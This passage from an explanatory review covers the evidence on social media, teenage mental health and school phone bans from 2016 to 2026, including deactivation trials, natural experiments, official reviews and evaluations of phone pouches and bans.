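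Twenge also objected to using "variation explained" to judge the size of an effect. A correlation of 0.20 is about three times one of 0.06, but squaring them gives 4% and 0.4%, so the gap looks tenfold and both look trivial. She answered the potato comparison with comparisons of her own, noting that among girls in the same data, social media use was more strongly associated with depression than heroin use was. The heroin comparison seems to me as misleading as the potato one. Very few teenagers use heroin, so its correlation with anything across a whole school population has to be small, however much it harms those few.

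The hardest disagreement was over the adjustments. In the British data the coefficient was −0.068 without them and −0.005 with them, so almost the whole link depends on whether they are justified. The Oxford pair had adjusted for factors such as closeness to parents, parents' own distress and the child's attitude to school. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) criticised the same practice in a companion study by the pair. If heavy use makes a girl quarrel with her parents, and the quarrels make her depressed, comparing only girls who are equally close to their parents will hide that harm. But if trouble at home causes both the phone use and the depression, leaving out the adjustment attributes to the phone harm that the trouble at home caused. A survey that questions each child once can't distinguish these two explanations.

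In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) used surveys that followed the same teenagers over time and looked at social media specifically. They found that effects between social media use and life satisfaction ran in both directions, differed between girls and boys, and were "small at best". In their answer to the 2020 letter, Orben and Przybylski compared technology use with listening to music. In Monitoring the Future, music's link with low well-being is over 30 times as strong as technology's. Unhappy teenagers probably listen to more music, and nobody proposes limiting it.

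The two sides have since moved closer on the size of the correlation. After Babel quotes a 2020 review in which Orben put the link between social media and well-being at between −0.10 and −0.15, and Haidt presents this as near-agreement, since the link is stronger for girls. They still disagree about what the correlation means. Odgers (2024), a psychologist reviewing Haidt's later book in *Nature*, wrote that where studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. The argument about averaging also continues, with Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) answering critics who accused them of blending years, ages, countries and technologies.

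Haidt's strongest point is that social media may harm a whole generation, including teenagers without accounts. None of these correlations can confirm or refute this. Twenge illustrates it with Emma, an imaginary 13-year-old who uses no social media and is lonely because her friends are all at home on Instagram. If this effect is large, the 4.5 SD problem disappears. The idea is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a weak correlation no longer counts against it. Researchers would need to compare places or periods with and without the platforms, or run experiments on whole groups of friends.

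### Advice to parents, 2016 to 2019

The American Academy of Pediatrics had long told parents to limit children's entertainment screen time to two hours a day. In 2016 it dropped that figure for schoolchildren and teenagers, and asked families to set consistent limits of their own that protected sleep and exercise. It still set a limit of one hour a day for children aged two to five. The old rule had treated a video call to a grandparent the same as an evening of television, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute's *Teens and screens* project similarly criticised "screen time" as a measure.

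Przybylski's group also questioned the limits for small children. According to Oxford's submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the group used 19,957 telephone interviews in which parents of two- to five-year-olds reported on their children's screen use, attachment, curiosity and mood. The group concluded that the evidence did not support the Academy's limits.

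The UK's chief medical officers issued their advice in February 2019, a few weeks after the Oxford reanalysis. They found associations between screen use and poor mental health but no proof that screen use was the cause, and they set no hourly limit. They advised families to keep phones out of bedrooms at night and away from the dinner table. That April the World Health Organization, concerned about inactivity and sleep, published time limits, but only for children under five. It recommended no screen time for babies and no more than an hour a day from the age of two.

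So in 2019 none of these three bodies gave a daily limit for teenagers, the group whose depression figures had risen. Twenge still suggested two hours or less of leisure use, the limit the Academy had abandoned. When the Science Media Centre, a British press office for researchers, collected reactions to the Oxford result, one scientist pointed out that the study measured how long children used technology but not what they did or when. A 12-year-old doing schoolwork in the afternoon counted the same as one scrolling through social media at 10 p.m.

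Politicians acted before researchers agreed. In 2018 a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into social media, screens and young people's health, the British health secretary warned publicly that social media endangered children's mental health, and France passed a law against phones in schools. The medical guidance relied on parents to carry it out and did not require platforms to change anything.

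## 2018 to 2026: experiments, official reviews and the dispute over cause

By 2019, surveys used in the debate over teenagers and smartphones had shown that heavy users of social media were somewhat unhappier than light users, but reanalysing the same surveys could not show whether the platforms were the reason. Economists instead paid people to stay off a platform for a few weeks, and compared places that had got a platform at different times. Almost everyone they studied was an adult, although the public argument was about children.

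### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, economists paid a random subset of their adult volunteers to deactivate their Facebook accounts. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* that those who deactivated watched more television alone, saw more of their friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also felt better by about 0.09 SD, enough to move someone in the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. They continued to use Facebook much less after the payments ended.

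The volunteers were unusual. Advertisements for the study reached 1.9 million Facebook users, and 2,897 of them entered the trial. The main results come from about 1,600 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102, so they leave out people who would have wanted far more money.

Two of the economists ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, offered 27% of their volunteers $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Asking both groups to quit reduced the risk that one would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted. The study therefore measured the effect of five extra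 weeks away. Participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

| Result | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who finished the trial | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | none detectable |
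| Improvement in the index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New position of the middle user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Group with the largest gain | people aged 35 and over | women aged 18–24 (0.111 SD) |

These gains are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, they are equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, over four times as much as leaving Facebook did.

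The Instagram result is also uncertain. If there were no real effect, a single measurement would show a result at least that large less than 2% of the time. But the researchers had measured 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after they adjusted for this, the result did not meet the threshold they had set in advance. The figure for young women fits the public worry about Instagram and girls, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Splitting a sample into enough groups can produce a large effect in one of them by chance, so the finding for young women deserves a separate trial.

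Participants who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, so the trial mostly compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. It provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time.

Less than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trial, and nobody under 18 could join. Several authors were Meta employees. Under their agreement with Meta, the outside academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

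The researchers also tested ordinary survey methods on the same people. Comparing heavy with light users, or following the same users over time, produced estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. If the same is true of teenagers, neither the tiny correlation in the 2019 Oxford reanalysis nor Haidt's larger one for girls is a good guide to how social media affects them.

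Smaller trials report larger improvements. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials that lasted at least a week, with an average improvement of 0.11 SD. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD among 151 people who left Facebook to 0.47 SD among 140 who gave up all social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials and found a 0.25 SD reduction in depression symptoms, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.41, after adjusting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

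It is hard to know which figure to trust. The ten pooled trials had about 150 people each, and their results varied more than chance would explain. But some small trials asked people to give up every platform, which is closer to what parents have in mind than swapping Instagram for TikTok. A cautious estimate is that a few weeks off social media helps the average adult by between 0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations.

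Larger figures in the news often come from studies with no comparison group. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that depression symptoms fell by 24.8% after young adults took a week off social media. The study did not randomly assign participants to the break. Some may have signed up at a bad moment and would have felt better a week later anyway.

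### Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used Facebook's early spread as a natural experiment. They matched its launch dates at 775 American colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health, and compared colleges that already had the site with colleges that did not yet have it.

The comparison assumes that, without Facebook, students' mental health would have changed in parallel at the colleges that got it early and those that got it late. As a check, the economists also compared students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time, which does not require that assumption.

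After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression questionnaire, that would raise the share of depressed students from 25% to 27%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits already put them at higher risk. More of those students reported a diagnosis of depression, therapy for it, or antidepressants. The harm grew with exposure over the two and a half years the data covered.

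The economists think unfavourable comparison with other students explains the pattern. Students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered more, and they had the most reason to feel left out when they saw other students' social lives. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. The economists found no significant sign that time wasted online was the cause.

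This study is the best evidence so far of what happens when a platform reaches a whole community, but the product it examined no longer exists. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the early site had profiles and friend lists but no feed and no general photo sharing. The Surgeon General nevertheless cited the study in the 2023 advisory on young people and social media. Today's platforms could be more harmful, because software now chooses what users see and keeps them there for longer. They could also be less harmful to people who have had years to learn how to handle them, as the economists note.

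### Why a trial on individuals can miss a school-wide effect

Haidt's argument about a whole generation implies that deactivation trials may understate the harm of social media. In a hypothetical example, a teenager's own use adds 0.05 SD to her distress, and her classmates' use adds 0.20 SD because they no longer meet after school. A trial that pays her to quit alone would correctly measure a benefit of 0.05 SD, because her classmates would still be using social media. If the whole school quit, her distress would fall by 0.25 SD, five times as much.

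*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from politics. Facebook showed some American users that their friends had voted. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and about 280,000 more among their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed most of the extra votes.

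Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes several ways other people's social media use could affect a teenager with no account. She might see posts that friends show her at school, catch their low mood, or miss plans they make online. Institutions may also adapt to the platforms. For example, a sports club might start announcing its matches only on Instagram.

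Trials also test the effects of quitting social media, whereas parents worry about what happens when their children join. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep the habit after three weeks away. Bak-Coleman's group compares this with taking a language app away from long-standing users for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed people's political views, but switching the other way did not.

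Short trials could understate or overstate the benefits of quitting social media. Smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a short trial would make quitting look harmful. Felton points out that the improvement in mood from leaving social media might fade as the novelty wears off.

Amy Orben, who led the 2019 reanalysis that sceptics still cite, co-wrote the 2025 paper. Although she is a leading sceptic of the survey evidence, she agrees that small effects in individual trials can't rule out large effects on a society. Her group expects such trials usually to underestimate the effects on society, though it accepts that some overestimate them.

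This weakens one argument against Haidt but doesn't support his case, because an effect that a trial cannot detect may not exist. Felton acknowledges this, and accepts that economic hardship has plausibly harmed teenagers too. A large community-wide effect should appear in the college study, because Facebook spread through whole student bodies. The effect there was 0.085 SD, about 40% higher than the 0.060 SD from paying individuals to leave Facebook in 2020. That difference is far smaller than the fivefold gap in the invented school, but early Facebook may be a poor guide to today's platforms.

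### Trials with teenagers

In 2026, with Australia's under-16 rule in force and other countries preparing their own, Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, collected the randomised experiments on cutting back social media. They concluded that nobody had tested cutting back on the children the laws cover, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*.

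The lawyer Paloma Llaneza noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on young people and families, and that her co-authors have ties to digital mental health companies. These interests, which the authors had declared, are a reason to read the paper's policy advice with care. They don't affect its main claim, that there has been no large trial with under-16s, because anyone can check it. Orben, who co-leads a trial meant to fill the gap, likewise said in the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* that she knew of no high-quality study that had removed or substantially reduced social media among healthy under-18s and examined the results.

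There have also been smaller experiments with teenagers. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* describes a study of 82 pupils aged 13 to 18 from British schools, designed mainly to find out whether teenagers would accept 21 days without smartphones and social media. A pilot of this size can show that a larger trial is feasible, but it is far too small to detect an effect of the size found in adults. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes a trial in Denmark with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers made participants decide again each time they went to open an app, to see whether this would interrupt habitual use.

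In 2026 the British government tested social media restrictions with 309 families who had children aged 13 to 17. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that each family tried one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes per app per day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or the removal of chosen apps. Interviewers spoke to parents and children before and after. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews* that the pilot should count as a feasibility study. It had no control group and no objective measure of sleep, and the families had volunteered, so they were probably keen to cut back already. Ministers announced social media curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds at about the same time.

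The largest trial designed to test cause and effect in this age group is in Bradford, in northern England. Its entry in a public trials register, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), gives a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. The researchers will assign whole school years at random, so that classmates get the same app. Half will get an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it overnight, and the other half will get one that only records use. Since 13-year-olds in Bradford average about three hours a day on social media, the limit should cut their use by around two-thirds. The main outcome is anxiety after six weeks.

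This design partly answers the objection to individual trials, though pupils will still have friends and siblings in other school years with no limit. The limit does not cover messaging apps such as WhatsApp, because families rely on them. Pupils in the same year resemble one another and share teachers and local events, so the trial's 4,500 pupils will provide much less information than 4,500 independent people would. A result near zero could mean that the effect is small or that the trial was too short to show it. Recruitment was due to run from September 2026 to March 2027, and the researchers aim to finish their analysis by the middle of summer 2027.

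Other teams have also moved to testing whole groups. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* records a trial that assigned entire schools in England and Wales either to use an app that rewards pupils for spending less time on social media or to wait for it. The programme ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health* describes a plan to randomise groups of friends, on the ground that assigning individuals may be the wrong way to test a change across society.

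Until large trials report, the best evidence about teenagers comes from studies that follow them for years. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* tracked 1,195 pupils in Melbourne with annual surveys from 2012 to 2022. Among teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more per 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour. The estimated risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13. The researchers adjusted for other influences, but the study is still correlational. Orben's group found that British adolescents with a mental health condition spend about 50 minutes a day longer on social media than others.

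### What official bodies concluded

American authorities have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, issued his advisory in May 2023. That December, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the US government on science, published its own review. In June 2024 Murthy went further and asked Congress to require warning labels on social platforms.

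| Who and when | What they concluded | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General, May 2023 | Nobody can yet say that social media is safe enough for children, and there are ample signs of risk | Action by companies, lawmakers and parents without waiting for full proof |
| National Academies, December 2023 | Published studies do not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the level of the population | Design standards for platforms and better data for researchers |
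| Surgeon General, June 2024 | Social media has links to significant mental health harms in adolescents, and its safety remains unproven | A warning label on platforms, which only Congress can require |

Both positions can be right, because they answer different questions. Deciding to warn parents requires only a reasonable suspicion of danger, while concluding that Instagram explains a national rise in depression requires a measured effect big enough to produce it. The technology newsletter Platformer makes the same distinction in *What a big study of teens says about social media* and complains that the two sides have been talking past each other.

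Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the committee's standard of proof ruled out establishing cause from studies that follow people over time, which implies that only experiments could establish it. But experiments on individuals tend to miss effects on whole communities. Under this standard, it would be nearly impossible to show harm to a population, even if the harm was real. The committee's finding is therefore weak evidence that social media is harmless, and the committee did not present it as evidence of that.

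Attempts to reach agreement have not settled much. In 2024 Haidt, Twenge, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and other researchers drafted a consensus statement on social media and adolescents' mental health. A year later, Allcott's team cited the draft as one of three sources for the remark that scholars disagree. In Britain the science department commissioned Orben's team to review the research. According to the Bradford trial's registration, scientific authorities in both countries have found the average causal effect unclear.

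### Haidt and Rausch's seven lines of evidence

Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch make the fullest case for large harm in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, an annual comparison of well-being between countries. They ask separately whether the platforms are reasonably safe for children and whether they have harmed whole populations. A summary, After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, presents seven kinds of evidence as if to a jury.

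The first three are testimony. Young people blame the platforms, and in one poll nearly half of those asked wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented. Parents, teachers and doctors blame them too. So do some of the companies' employees, in internal messages that lawsuits have made public. Testimony is good evidence about bullying, sexual approaches and lost sleep, which people can observe directly. It's much weaker on the causes of depression, because a depressed teenager can't know how she would have felt without Instagram, and she has heard for years that Instagram is to blame.

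The other four are kinds of research. Surveys show that heavy users, especially girls, have more depression than light users. Studies over time find that heavier use predicts later symptoms. Haidt and Rausch overstate that evidence when they call it clear and consistent, because Orben's 2019 study found small effects in both directions. They say that some studies find both, but that heavier use still predicts later depression in those studies.

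For experimental evidence, Haidt and Rausch rely on a 2025 analysis of 32 trials, which found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. Most of those trials lasted only a week or two, and most participants were young adults. Haidt and Rausch argue that a whole community would gain more by cutting down together, because teenagers who quit alone lose touch with their friends. They call this a "collective action trap" in a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where both work.

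Natural experiments are their strongest evidence about populations. High-speed internet reached some regions of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States earlier than others, and researchers found worse mental health where it arrived, including more hospital diagnoses and more suicides. The harm fell mostly on young people, especially young women and girls. These studies cover whole communities and don't rely only on how teenagers say they feel. But fast internet also brought online games, pornography and streaming video, so the studies don't measure the effect of social media by itself. They support the claim that something online harmed young people, and the larger effect on girls points towards social media, which girls tend to use more than boys do.

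Haidt and Rausch then overreach when they multiply rates of harm by the number of users. A survey of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 found that 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. From this they estimate that 5.7 million American adolescents receive such advances every week. The United States has only about 13 million people aged 13 to 15, and 13% of them is fewer than 2 million. The larger figure is right only if the rate also holds for people well outside the surveyed age group and nearly all of them use Instagram. Even the smaller number would be a serious safety problem, and recognising it doesn't require a trial that measures effects in SD.

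The sceptics replied in the next chapter of the same *World Happiness Report*, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*. In it, the Oxford researchers Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) point out that scientific organisations have reached different conclusions and recommended different policies. *From social media to artificial intelligence*, which Przybylski wrote with Karen Mansfield and four others, appraised recent reviews of technology and children's mental health and traced the reviews' faults to the underlying research. Pooling many weak studies does not produce strong evidence. One earlier review of social media and well-being used 226 correlational studies, and the 2025 deactivation trial gives good reason to doubt causal conclusions drawn from such studies.

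The Oxford group wants scientists to build up findings in small steps before they advise parents and governments. Odgers is blunter. In a talk described in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she drew on studies she has run since 2008 with thousands of children aged 10 to 14 to argue that the panic is mostly fiction. That goes too far in the other direction, because the adult trials and the college study together are hard to reconcile with no effect at all. However, the sizes of the effects they found are weak evidence about younger children.

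The sceptics have a stronger case on policy. Australia switched off under-16s' accounts before anyone had run a large trial of doing so in that age group. Haidt and Rausch would answer that children also got smartphones and social media without a trial, and that sellers should have to show their products are safe.

### What the evidence supports in late 2026

The best-supported effects are small. Adults who leave Facebook for several weeks feel slightly better on average, and the arrival of an early version of Facebook at American colleges made students' mental health slightly worse. The effect on students was greater among those who were already vulnerable, so averages are a poor guide to the children most at risk.

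Researchers can still only guess how much of the rise in teenage depression this explains. With strong assumptions, Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. In the 2025 trial, people aged 18 to 24 benefited from leaving Instagram by an amount equal to about 17% of the decline in that age group's mental health between 2008 and 2022. Allcott's team warned against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline, because a few people leaving for five weeks is very different from nearly everyone using it for 15 years. These figures are compatible with social media being one important cause among several, but they don't establish that it is the main one. According to Platformer, Haidt and Rausch acknowledge in their chapter that the evidence for social media as a primary cause of the 2010s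 trend is mixed.

For children under 16, researchers have found a consistent association and some evidence that heavy use comes before symptoms, but no large trial has reported results. A parent deciding about one child can reasonably rely on the adult trials, because that child, like the trial participants, would be quitting while others stayed. A government deciding for a whole age group has less evidence to go on. The Bradford analysis is due about 18 months after Australia's age limit took effect.

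## 2018 to 2026: phone restrictions in schools and what they achieved

Governments began to restrict phones in schools about seven years before Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect, with little evidence of what the restrictions would do. The largest evaluations came out in 2026, when more than half of the world's countries already had such restrictions. They found that strict bans substantially reduced phone use at school but barely changed average test scores.

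### From France to 114 education systems

In 2018 France passed a law that bars pupils from using phones at school until they are about 15 and lets upper secondary schools decide for themselves. By 2023, fewer than a quarter of countries had a national ban, according to a report on technology in education by UNESCO, the United Nations education agency. Teacher magazine's *UNESCO calls for smartphone ban in schools* (2023) presented the report as a call for a ban. *To ban or not to ban?* (2025), from the GEM Report team that produced it, gave a milder summary, that schools should use technology in class only when it supports learning.

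Bans then spread quickly. The 2026 figure comes from a UNESCO count that Business Today (2026) reported.

| Date | Education systems with a national ban | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | no figure | 24% |
| End of 2023 | 60 | 30% |
| End of 2024 | 79 | 40% |
| March 2026 | 114 | 58% |

These national bans vary a good deal. The Dutch government agreed with schools to take phones out of secondary classrooms from January 2024. Brazil passed a national law in January 2025, two years after Rio de Janeiro banned phones in its schools except for teaching. A South Korean law against using phones in lessons took effect in March 2026, four years after the country dropped its midnight gaming curfew.

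Florida was the first US state to act on phones in schools, in May 2023. By the start of the 2025–26 school year, 31 states and the District of Columbia had taken some action, according to KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a guide for Kansas legislators. Figlio and Özek (2026) reported in *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* that by May 2026, 22 states and the District had banned phones for the whole school day and another 19 states had passed looser laws. In November, Barshay (2026) put the total at "at least" 40 states and the District in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*.

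The number of US states that restrict phones in schools depends on what counts as a restriction. Some states restrict phones directly, while others only require school districts to write a policy, offer them money to write one, or recommend that they do. Ballotpedia's *State policies on cellphone use in K-12 public schools* found 41 states with a law or policy in February 2026, of which 32 banned or limited phones in classrooms.

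Official counts also miss schools that acted on their own. England had no law against phones in schools when researchers at the University of Birmingham listed 1,341 state secondary schools with published phone policies. Of these, 1,245 already barred pupils from using phones for recreation during the school day. Some English schools had banned phones by 2012, so the usual starting date of 2018 marks when governments began to act.

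### When pupils may use phones and where they keep them

Under a lessons-only rule, pupils can use their phones at lunch and between classes. A whole-day rule, which Americans call "bell-to-bell", covers breaks as well. Under either rule, many schools let pupils keep phones in their bags, out of sight. This costs nothing, but teachers have to catch pupils who break the rule. Other schools make pupils use lockers or hand phones in, and a few forbid phones on the premises.

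Lockable pouches rely less on teachers. On arrival, each pupil seals their phone in a fabric case with a magnetic lock and carries it all day. The case opens only at magnetic bases around the school, which pupils use at the end of the day or in an emergency. Yondr, the main supplier, first became known for its pouches at concerts. Nearly 5,000 American schools were using pouches by 2026, according to *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026).

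In February 2026, Allcott's team and the polling company Gallup also surveyed about 1,200 American middle and high school pupils on how their schools handled phones. A whole-day ban was reported by 39%, while 48% could use phones at lunch or between classes and 13% reported no schoolwide restriction. About half kept phones in their bags or pockets, 16% used lockers and 8% used pouches. So although 41 states had school phone policies, about three in five pupils could still use a phone at some point in the school day.

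### Phone use at school and over the whole day

In the Florida school district that Figlio and Özek studied, one of the ten largest in the country, pupils had to keep phones in their bags all day, and staff could confiscate a phone or suspend its owner. To measure use, the researchers counted location signals from phones at each school and subtracted the count recorded on training days, when only staff were there. Daily phone visits per 100 high school pupils fell from 46 to 10 in the first year. In middle schools (ages about 11 to 14), they fell from 62 to 31, then to 24 the year after.

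Pouches also reduced phone use, but by how much depends on the measure. Teachers told Allcott's team that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13% after schools introduced pouches. Phone location signals fell by only about 30% by the third year. The researchers regard 30% as a minimum estimate of the reduction, because the signals include adults' phones and a phone can send them from inside a pouch. The teachers' figures probably overstate the reduction, since teachers had to recall phone use before the change.

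Parents who worry about social media may care more about their children's phone use over the whole day than during school hours. The Birmingham researchers measured both in their SMART Schools study, published as *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 English schools that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, including 32 minutes less on social media. Over a whole weekday, the two groups' phone use was almost identical.

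The simplest explanation is that pupils made up the time after school. But the true difference over the whole weekday could be anywhere from about half an hour less to half an hour more, so some of the 40 minutes may have been a real reduction. The two groups of pupils may also have had different habits to begin with.

### Test scores

The first results were encouraging. The economists Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy asked schools in four English cities when they had banned phones, and compared exam results before and after. Their 2016 paper reported that results improved by about 0.07 standard deviations, with most of the gain among the weakest pupils. A similar study in Sweden found no academic effect. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson found that bans in middle schools improved girls' grades.

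In a randomised trial of nearly 17,000 students at ten higher education institutions in India, some groups had to put their phones in a box at the start of every lecture for a semester, while others carried on as usual. Wharton, where lead researcher Alp Sungu works, reports an average gain in grades of 0.07 standard deviations, and about twice that for students who had been struggling. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), gave 0.086. Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that phones in class hold students back, but the students were adults, and the ban had little effect in science and engineering.

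The three main American studies found much less. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) examined a Florida district. Because every school there had the same ban, the study compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them little. If phones were the problem, the heavy-use schools should have gained more, and in the second year they did. This method probably understates the benefit, because the light-use schools may have gained something too.

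Allcott's team used Yondr's sales records to find 1,777 middle and high schools that adopted phone pouches between 2023 and 2025, and compared their average scores with those of similar schools that did not. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, followed about 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools and measured how much each progressed between autumn and spring.

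| Study | Effect on scores or grades | New position of the middle pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Beland and Murphy, England | +0.07 SD | 53rd percentile |
| Sungu's trial, India | +0.07 SD | 53rd percentile |
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | +1.1 percentiles in the second year | 51st percentile |
| Allcott and colleagues, US pouches | −0.002 SD | 50th percentile |
| Burland and colleagues, US pouches | +0.009 SD a year | 50th percentile |

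The average effects in the two pouch studies are closer than they look. Allcott's team could rule out an average gain above 0.008 SD, and the Harvard estimate is barely larger. The studies differ more on later years. The Harvard team found that pupils at pouch schools kept learning slightly faster after the first year, so the gains should add up to nearly 0.03 SD after three years. Allcott's team found no such build-up, and its estimates for the later years were slightly below zero but too uncertain to show a decline.

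Their average also combines different results for different age groups. Maths scores rose by 0.024 SD in high schools but fell by about half as much in middle schools. Allcott's team suggests that younger pupils may be more likely to find other ways to misbehave. They also suggest that pouches reduced phone use less in middle schools, so those schools had the disruption of a new rule with less benefit. They acknowledge that this explanation is a guess.

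The Harvard team describes its result as one to two extra weeks of teaching a year, or about half the annual decline in American achievement before the pandemic. Barshay, who reports on education research, thinks this makes a tiny number sound large, and notes that she learned in graduate school to call even 0.1 standard deviations quite small. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist on the team, told her that pouches, at about $25 each, offer better value than tutoring, which may raise scores far more but can cost thousands of dollars a pupil.

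A gain this small can be worth $25, but it can't undo much of the decline. If it lasted through all seven years of American middle and high school, a pupil would finish about 0.06 SD ahead, while scores among 13- and 14-year-olds fell by about 0.3 SD between 2013 and 2024.

In the Harvard data, strict bans seemed to reduce the share of pupils whose reading fell far behind in a given year, whatever level they had started from, a possible benefit that the average does not show. Phones may seriously harm the learning of a few pupils while having very little effect on the rest.

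### Discipline, absence and bullying

Punishments rose when schools began to enforce bans. In the Florida district, suspensions were 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. The ban raised in-school suspensions among Black pupils by about 30% but had no significant effect on white or Hispanic pupils. Suspensions across the district returned to their old level in the second year, although Figlio and Özek's 2025 paper found that the increase in middle and high schools had only begun to fade. Phone pouches raised suspension rates by about 16% in their first year, but this effect also faded.

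Higher suspension figures don't necessarily mean worse behaviour, because a new rule creates a new offence. But suspended pupils still miss lessons, and the unequal effect in Florida is a harm that schools could reduce by choosing milder penalties. The rise at pouch schools suggests that sealing phones away doesn't avoid most of the confrontations.

Absences are harder to interpret. Unexcused absences in Florida fell by 5% to 10%, enough to account for nearly half of the improvement in test scores at middle and high schools, but phone pouches had no measurable effect on attendance nationally.

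The European studies of bullying are more favourable to phone bans than the American one. Abrahamsson found less bullying after Norwegian schools banned phones, and researchers in Spain also linked bans to a reduction. Allcott's team found no change in how likely pupils thought they were to be bullied online by someone from school. Brian Jacob, one of the team, told the University of Michigan that this surprised him, because many teachers and pupils had blamed phone use at school for much of the problem. The American question covered only online bullying, which can continue after school, so it could have missed a fall in bullying during the school day.

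### Well-being

SMART Schools was mainly a study of mental well-being. Pupils completed a questionnaire scored from 14 to 70, and researchers consider 3 points the smallest difference that matters. After adjustments, pupils at restrictive schools scored 0.48 points lower than the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. There was also no clear difference in anxiety, depression, sleep, exercise or classroom behaviour.

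The study was big enough to rule out a benefit of 3 points, but not one of about 0.12 SD, which is larger than the average gain adults got from leaving Facebook for several weeks. "No difference" here therefore means no large difference. The researchers concluded that their findings do not support school bans in their current form. They also found that pupils who spent more time on their phones overall had worse well-being, and suggested that schools treat phone rules as one part of a broader approach.

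Pupils at American schools that adopted phone pouches reported well-being about 0.2 standard deviations lower in the first year and 0.16 higher by the third. Allcott's team suggests that pupils disliked the change and then adjusted. However, the drop came mainly from schools that adopted pouches in 2025, which have only one year of data. The later improvement came from schools that started in 2023, where well-being had hardly changed at first. The pattern may therefore result from combining two different groups of schools, and nobody yet knows whether well-being will recover in the 2025 group. Schools also chose whether to run the survey, and only a small minority did.

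Abrahamsson's Norwegian study had the most positive results: students had fewer consultations for mental health problems after bans. In India, the box rule did not change students' overall well-being, although they reported slightly more fear of missing out.

### Why the results differ

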